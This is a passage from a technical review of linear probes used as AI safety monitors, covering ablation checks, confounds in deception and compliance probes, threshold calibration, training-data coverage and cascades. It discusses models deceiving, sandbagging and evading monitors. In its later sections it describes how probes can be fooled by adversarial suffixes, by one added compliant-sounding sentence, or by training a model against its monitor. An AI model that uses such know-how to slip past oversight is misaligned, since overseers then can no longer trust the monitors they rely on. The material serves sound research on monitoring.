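Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. Researchers project the direction out while the model runs and measure whether the behaviour becomes less common than after removing a random direction. But Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that a null result often means little, because the ablation hasn't removed the information about the concept.

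Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. In one model, a probe for the answer had an accuracy of 0.987. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a newly trained probe reached 0.988. On this task and one about permutations, removing a single direction reduced the models' performance above chance by at most 4.9%. Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to remove up to 100 of 128 dimensions. This reduced performance above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 4%.

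This objection applies mainly to the weights of trained probes, because removing d disables every linear probe on the data used to compute d. Training a new probe on separate ablated texts would show whether the removal also works on them.

Even removing all the linearly readable information about a concept may not change the model's behaviour. In one of Jiang's runs, removing 23 directions brought the new probe close to chance, yet the model still solved the task. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form.

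A 2026 forum post proposes making ablation a routine check for safety probes. Its author compared mean-difference and logistic directions for refusal and sycophancy. Every usable direction could detect and steer the behaviour, but removing it didn't always reduce the behaviour. On Llama-3, removing either direction reduced refusals, but only removing the mean difference reduced sycophancy. On Gemma-2, removing the logistic direction reduced refusals, while removing the mean difference raised them by 3 percentage points.

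The author blames variation that has nothing to do with the behaviour but contributes to d. The proposed check has four steps:

1. Compute d, and a corrected version from activations without their direction of greatest within-class variation.
2. Use d if the cosine between the two is at least 0.80. Otherwise use the corrected version.
3. Project the chosen direction out at every token and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
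4. Accept the direction only if the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero on the expected side.

On Gemma-2, the cosine was 0.54, and removing the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points. If the correction only deletes d's component along the high-variance direction, a cosine of 0.80 means that component made up 36% of d's squared length.

In the truth-and-length example, d = (1, 0) and the within-class variation is greatest along (1, 1). The corrected direction is (0.5, −0.5), and its cosine with d is 0.71, so the check selects it. This direction is close to that of the discriminant, (1, −0.9). But if d were (1, 1), the correction would remove it entirely. The direction of greatest variation isn't always a confound, since some lies may be more deceptive than others.

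In 17 of 22 cases, the check found a direction that passed, and it raised an alarm in the other five. Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.92 would have sorted these cases the same way, but the author chose 0.80 using the same data and doubts that it transfers to other behaviours. The tests cover two behaviours in four model families. Later layers might restore what the ablation removes, and a direction can also pass because it contains a confound that the model needs.

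### A perfect score that depended on one tag

A separate forum post describes an audit of a probe meant to detect whether a model believes that someone is watching it (monitoring awareness). The probe had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting one tag from the prompt lowered it to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length hardly changed it. Ablating the probe's direction did not remove the behaviour. The author concluded that the probe was tracking the prompt text.

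The tag result is weaker evidence than it looks. The tag indicated whether the user was on a free tier, which was how the model could infer that it was being monitored. If nothing else distinguished the two conditions, deleting the tag would reduce even a perfect probe for monitoring awareness to chance. A stronger test would express monitoring in other words and also use the same tag where it has nothing to do with monitoring. If the probe's output followed the tag in both cases, the probe would be detecting the tag's text rather than awareness of monitoring.

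The author also audited a refusal direction to check that the tests could produce a positive result. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts containing the same trigger words with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for text statistics. Ablating the direction reduced refusals from 79% to 47%, while ablating a random direction changed them by 2 points.

### An invented deception probe, tested in order of cost

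Suppose a developer trains two deception probes, one of each kind. In the training data, 90% of lies and 10% of honest replies come from role-play. All scores below are invented, except the 0.90 for role-play alone, which follows from these percentages.

| Test | Mean difference | Logistic | Verdict the result permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same sources | 0.92 | 0.96 | Something separates the classes |
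| Role-play label alone, no activations | 0.90 | 0.90 | Role-play could explain most of both scores |
| Shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.51 | No sign of a faulty procedure |
| Embedding layer | 0.84 | 0.88 | Individual words are a strong shortcut |
| Left-out dataset | 0.70 | 0.68 | Neither probe generalizes well |
| Reversed test set | 0.27 | 0.34 | Both probes rank role-play above deception |
| Reversed test set after erasing role-play and retraining | 0.70 | 0.80 | The activations contain a signal for lying beyond role-play |

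The role-play baseline takes almost no work to run and shows which reversed set to build. The results on the reversed set show that the original probes are unfit for use, whatever their AUROC on ordinary data. The erased probes are worth pursuing, so the developer collects balanced training data, with role-play in half of each class, and trains both probes again.

The behavioural tests come last because they require the model to write replies and someone to judge them. Adding the new mean difference raises the share of deceptive replies from 10% to 40%, and none of 20 random directions raises it above 15%. The developer can say that adding this direction is enough to increase deception.

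On prompts that normally produce lies 60% of the time, removing the logistic direction leaves the rate at 58%. A new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.81 on the ablated activations, so this result doesn't show whether the model needs the information. Removing the mean difference lowers the rate to 45%, with a confidence interval that excludes zero change, while removing random directions leaves it at 60%. A new probe then scores 0.52 on separate ablated texts, which is close to chance. The developer can conclude that the model partly relies on something in the mean difference when it lies on these prompts. But if a user requested every lie in the balanced data, the model could be relying on information about the request rather than about lying.

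## What follows for safety monitors

If a monitor's probe is close to a mean difference, its behaviour depends mostly on the two sets of texts used to compute it. Developers can usually improve the monitor more by changing those texts than by fitting the weights differently. The texts also limit what the score means. A threshold that works on one mix of traffic can fail on another.

### The contrast matters more than the fitting method

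Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC among deception probes trained on Gemma 2 9B. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the Gemma probes covered only three layers.

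Natarajan and colleagues found that a different pair of instructions raised AUROC on one dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. All their probes used logistic regression, so the study doesn't compare the effect of wording with that of the fitting method. In studies by Sim and Park and by Mallen and colleagues, switching between the mean difference and logistic regression changed average AUROC on unfamiliar data by about 0.01 or less, although the change was larger on some individual datasets.

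They also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Across ten test datasets, the probe with generic instructions averaged 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

The larger gain is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset by its score on that same dataset. When they chose it using half of a dataset, the same probe was best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a test set for each type of deception. The probe whose instructions named that type was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three by chance. Knowing the threat therefore helps, but the type of deception named in a probe's instructions doesn't reliably predict what the probe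 will detect.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the instructions capture an intent to deceive, but a compliance confound could explain some of the same results. In one example, the system prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the generic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the same answer as honest.

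Changing the contrast can also improve detection of one threat while weakening detection of others. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak detector that compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. They replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with ones resembling an attack that appends an optimized string to a request. In Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other kinds of attack fell from 79% to 73%. In Mistral, detection fell for both the targeted attack and the others. This detector isn't a linear probe, but a class mean involves a similar trade-off, because adding one kind of example to a class of fixed size leaves less weight for the rest.

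### A compliance score that doesn't use the rule

A probe is named after its labels, but those labels may fit several properties. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a mean-difference probe called the Internal Compliance Score. Given a rule and a case, it is supposed to detect whether the case violates the rule. Its AUROC averaged 0.952 across 20 regulatory domains in a small Llama model.

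The researchers then deleted the rule from every text and recomputed the direction. The AUROC was 0.955, and it was the same when they substituted a rule from a different domain. A sentiment direction computed from film reviews reached 0.914 on the original task. The probe therefore mostly detects whether a case sounds like a violation, which is a much weaker property than its name suggests.

A second benchmark made that shortcut useless. Each of its 200 templates combines two rules with two cases, so every rule and every case appears once in a violation and once in a compliant example. As in Leung's negation test, only something the model computes from the combination of rule and case can separate the classes. The original score had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54 in three models. The best probe retrained on this data was a small neural network, which reached 0.67. A language model that reasoned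 step by step reached 0.85 on a subsample, so the task was solvable.

### Thresholds can fail when the ranking survives

The tests on new collections of harmful prompts suggested that a fixed threshold can fail when all the scores shift, even if their ranking stays the same. If the scores are normally distributed and rise by one standard deviation, a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate will have a 26% rate.

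Sadhu and colleagues measured this effect by applying each domain's direction and threshold to the other domains. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 to 0.943. Thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate gave a median rate of 7% on other domains, but at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs.

Logistic regression doesn't prevent the problem. Tehabsim and colleagues trained logistic probes in four models and set thresholds that flagged 5% of 200 curated, harmless instructions. At those thresholds, the probes flagged 12% to 20% of real users' harmless prompts in one collection and 15% to 26% in another. The curated instructions came from a source that also supplied harmless training examples, so they probably scored lower than they otherwise would have, which would have lowered the thresholds.

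Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false positives close to 5%, but average detection across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. With a 1% false-positive target, average detection was only 19–42%, even though the average AUROCs were 0.88–0.95.

In one case, the probe had an AUROC of 0.88 but caught only 0.2% of attacks at a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts. This can happen when all the attacks score in a narrow band. If every attack scored above 88% of harmless prompts and below the other 12%, AUROC would be 0.88, but no attack would cross the threshold. The attacks in this test all used the same harmful request, which makes a narrow band likely.

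Developers also need enough harmless examples to set a threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies a standard calculation to monitors for AI agents. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the chance that the threshold's true false-positive rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that chance below 5%, a developer needs 59 cases when α is 5% and 299 when α is 1%. If an alarm stops a whole task, ten turns of one task count as a single case.

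This calculation assumes that the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the traffic. In Gao's test on hijacked agents, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10% produced rates of 19% to 20% with the two main monitors. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. Gao considers the test too small for a firm estimate.

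### How many examples, and of what kinds

How many training examples a probe needs depends on what those examples contain.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction. The probes scored each token linearly and combined the scores with learned weights. For each learning curve, he estimated how many examples produced half of the eventual gain in AUROC. The median was 22 examples for both high stakes and harm, and 164 for instruction following.

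Most of the apparent extra difficulty of instruction following disappeared when the training and test conversations were of the same kind, such as unjustified refusals. The medians were then 7 to 11 for all three targets. The targets differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the others. On generated conversations, these transfer AUROCs were 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instruction following.

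Checkervarty turns this into a planning rule. With K kinds of conversation and a transfer AUROC of T, a mixed training set needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set containing only the right kind. If transfer is perfect, R is 1. If it is at chance, R is K. For the six kinds of instruction following, T = 0.80 gives R = 3, while the measured value was about 5. On real conversations, the rule was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test sets, so it is useful for rough budgets.

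High transfer between generated conversations doesn't prove that a probe has learned the concept, because the same language model may write every positive example in a similar way. On real conversations, the transfer AUROCs were lower, at 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. Adding more generated examples didn't close the gap. Even with the right kind of conversation, probes trained on them levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for probes trained on real examples.

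### What the Gemini probes needed

Google DeepMind's work on cyber-attack requests shows that data and architecture can both matter. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on data that included harmless security questions resembling attacks. In a mean difference, such examples would cancel much of the topic term. The researchers tested the probes on several distribution shifts, including prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table gives error rates at thresholds chosen on validation data.

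| Probe | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

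The linear probe fails on long attacks because it averages activations across tokens. In a million-token prompt, a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes 0.01% of the mean activation. A mean-difference probe with mean pooling would have the same problem, even if its direction matched the concept perfectly.

The second probe in the table is trained in the same way as the first and differs only in how it combines the token scores. It catches nearly all the long attacks but raises many more false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn security conversations. Using attention within ten-token windows worked nearly as well on long prompts as training on them directly, which cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

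These gains show that the probes can find a signal in a long prompt, but not whether that signal is harmful intent or something that usually accompanies it. The windowed attention probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

### Do richer probes avoid the problem?

A more flexible classifier can use an artifact as easily as a concept if both predict its labels. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this with pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. Schwarz first computed mean differences in five models from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. Their AUROCs were at least 0.996 on other broad data but 0.70 to 0.86 on the 70 main pairs. At the original thresholds, they flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

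Schwarz then trained logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a small neural network on the same broad data. These classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on the matched pairs recovered the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in the three models he tested. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but a probe could separate the original training data without using it.

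*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared a wider range of probes on four sets of lies unlike the training examples. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the mean-difference probe had an average AUROC of 0.41, and logistic regression averaged 0.47. A probe that also used products of coordinates averaged 0.42, and one restricted to two dimensions, meant to separate truth from negation, averaged 0.48.

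These averages combine opposite results. The fitting method clearly mattered on lies about the model's own identity, where logistic regression reached 0.84 at the deeper of two layers and the mean difference reached only 0.44. On false denials of dangerous knowledge, all of these probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19, so they ranked the lies below the honest answers. Probes trained and tested within each dataset averaged 0.93, but they read activations from a follow-up question and could also use that dataset's artifacts.

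Using sparse autoencoder features instead of activations brought no consistent gain in Gemma-2-27B. The lies in the training data affected which test sets the Mistral probe performed well on. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best choice, so adding more kinds of lies doesn't always help.

Restricting the directions a probe can use is more promising. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic probe on deceptive role-play in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, then had a language model read the texts at both ends of each direction and rate whether the contrast between them should hold in other settings. Training the probe on only the 19 highest-rated directions raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider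 trading and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

A search that used labels from the target data reached 0.929 and 0.832, so the judge missed many useful directions on the sandbagging data. The directions with the largest weights in the ordinary probe often seemed to represent surface features of the role-play. But the judge was also given only role-play examples. If an artifact accompanied deception in all of them, the judge could describe it plausibly and keep it. Yoo and Skapars didn't test the selected directions by removing them from the model.

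Attention pooling mainly helps a probe find the relevant tokens. In the Gemini tests, it reduced missed jailbreaks from 70.5% to 2.4%, but the probe still missed 87.9% of long attacks. In EleutherAI's tests on new texts from the training datasets, attention probes mostly matched the better of mean and last-token pooling. On short biographies, one attention probe put its weight on words related to gender. Attention pooling didn't remove this shortcut, but the attention weights made it easier to see.

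Wu and Wei found that an all-layer probe overtook a last-token linear probe when training labels were plentiful. They built their test pairs the same way as their training pairs, so the result doesn't show that the all-layer probe performs better under distribution shift. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that expressive probes trained on large, diverse sets of falsehoods detect sabotage and unspoken deception. Because this approach combines a more expressive probe with broader training data, its success doesn't show how much the probe contributed.

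### When a useful correlate is enough

A monitor can be useful even if it doesn't isolate a concept. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and a probe that detects dangerous topics flags 90% of them along with 10% of harmless requests. It flags 10.8% of traffic, and about one flagged request in twelve is harmful. Sending only the flagged requests to a classifier that uses more compute cuts that classifier's workload by 89%, but a tenth of the harmful requests never reach it.

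Kramár and colleagues use this kind of cascade. Their probe classifies the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

A mean difference is easy to use for a first check because it has no penalty to tune. With ten training pairs per domain, the Internal Compliance Score still averaged an AUROC of 0.939, and this varied little across random draws of ten pairs. The direction d is an average, so a developer can calculate how much each text or source contributes to it and drop a suspicious source without retraining anything else. Logistic weights are harder to inspect because they also depend on the penalty and the covariance.

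The score can be useful even when its name is misleading. Sadhu and colleagues used it to choose among five replies in a task where a program could check whether a reply followed the instructions. The chosen replies did so 5.2 percentage points more often than randomly chosen ones.

This defence depends on the correlation holding in the traffic being monitored. Schwarz's matched requests suggest that it fails for a topic detector if many legitimate users are security researchers. Recalibrating the threshold can reduce false alarms, but it can't fix a ranking based on topic. Training data for one setting may also be too narrow for another. When Sadhu and colleagues tested the score on benchmarks absent from its training data, the average AUROC was 0.56 with ten training pairs in total and 0.71 with about ten from each training source.

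Someone can also deliberately break the correlation. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to a case hid 72% of the violations that the compliance score had caught. In a stronger attack on 20 prompts, the researchers optimized a short suffix against the score. When they then used the score to select replies, the share that followed the instructions fell from 70% to zero.

Training a model against its monitor creates a similar pressure. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that such training can teach the model to evade the monitor instead of behaving better, depending on the detector, the training algorithm and the regularization. If the probe detects only a correlate of deception, the model can lower the probe's score by changing the correlate while still deceiving.

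The defence also covers only some uses of the score. A correlate is enough to justify sending a conversation for review, because the reviewer can correct a false alarm, but not to justify accusing a model of lying or certifying that a reply follows a particular rule. A low score is even weaker evidence, because the monitor will miss harmful cases that lack the correlate.
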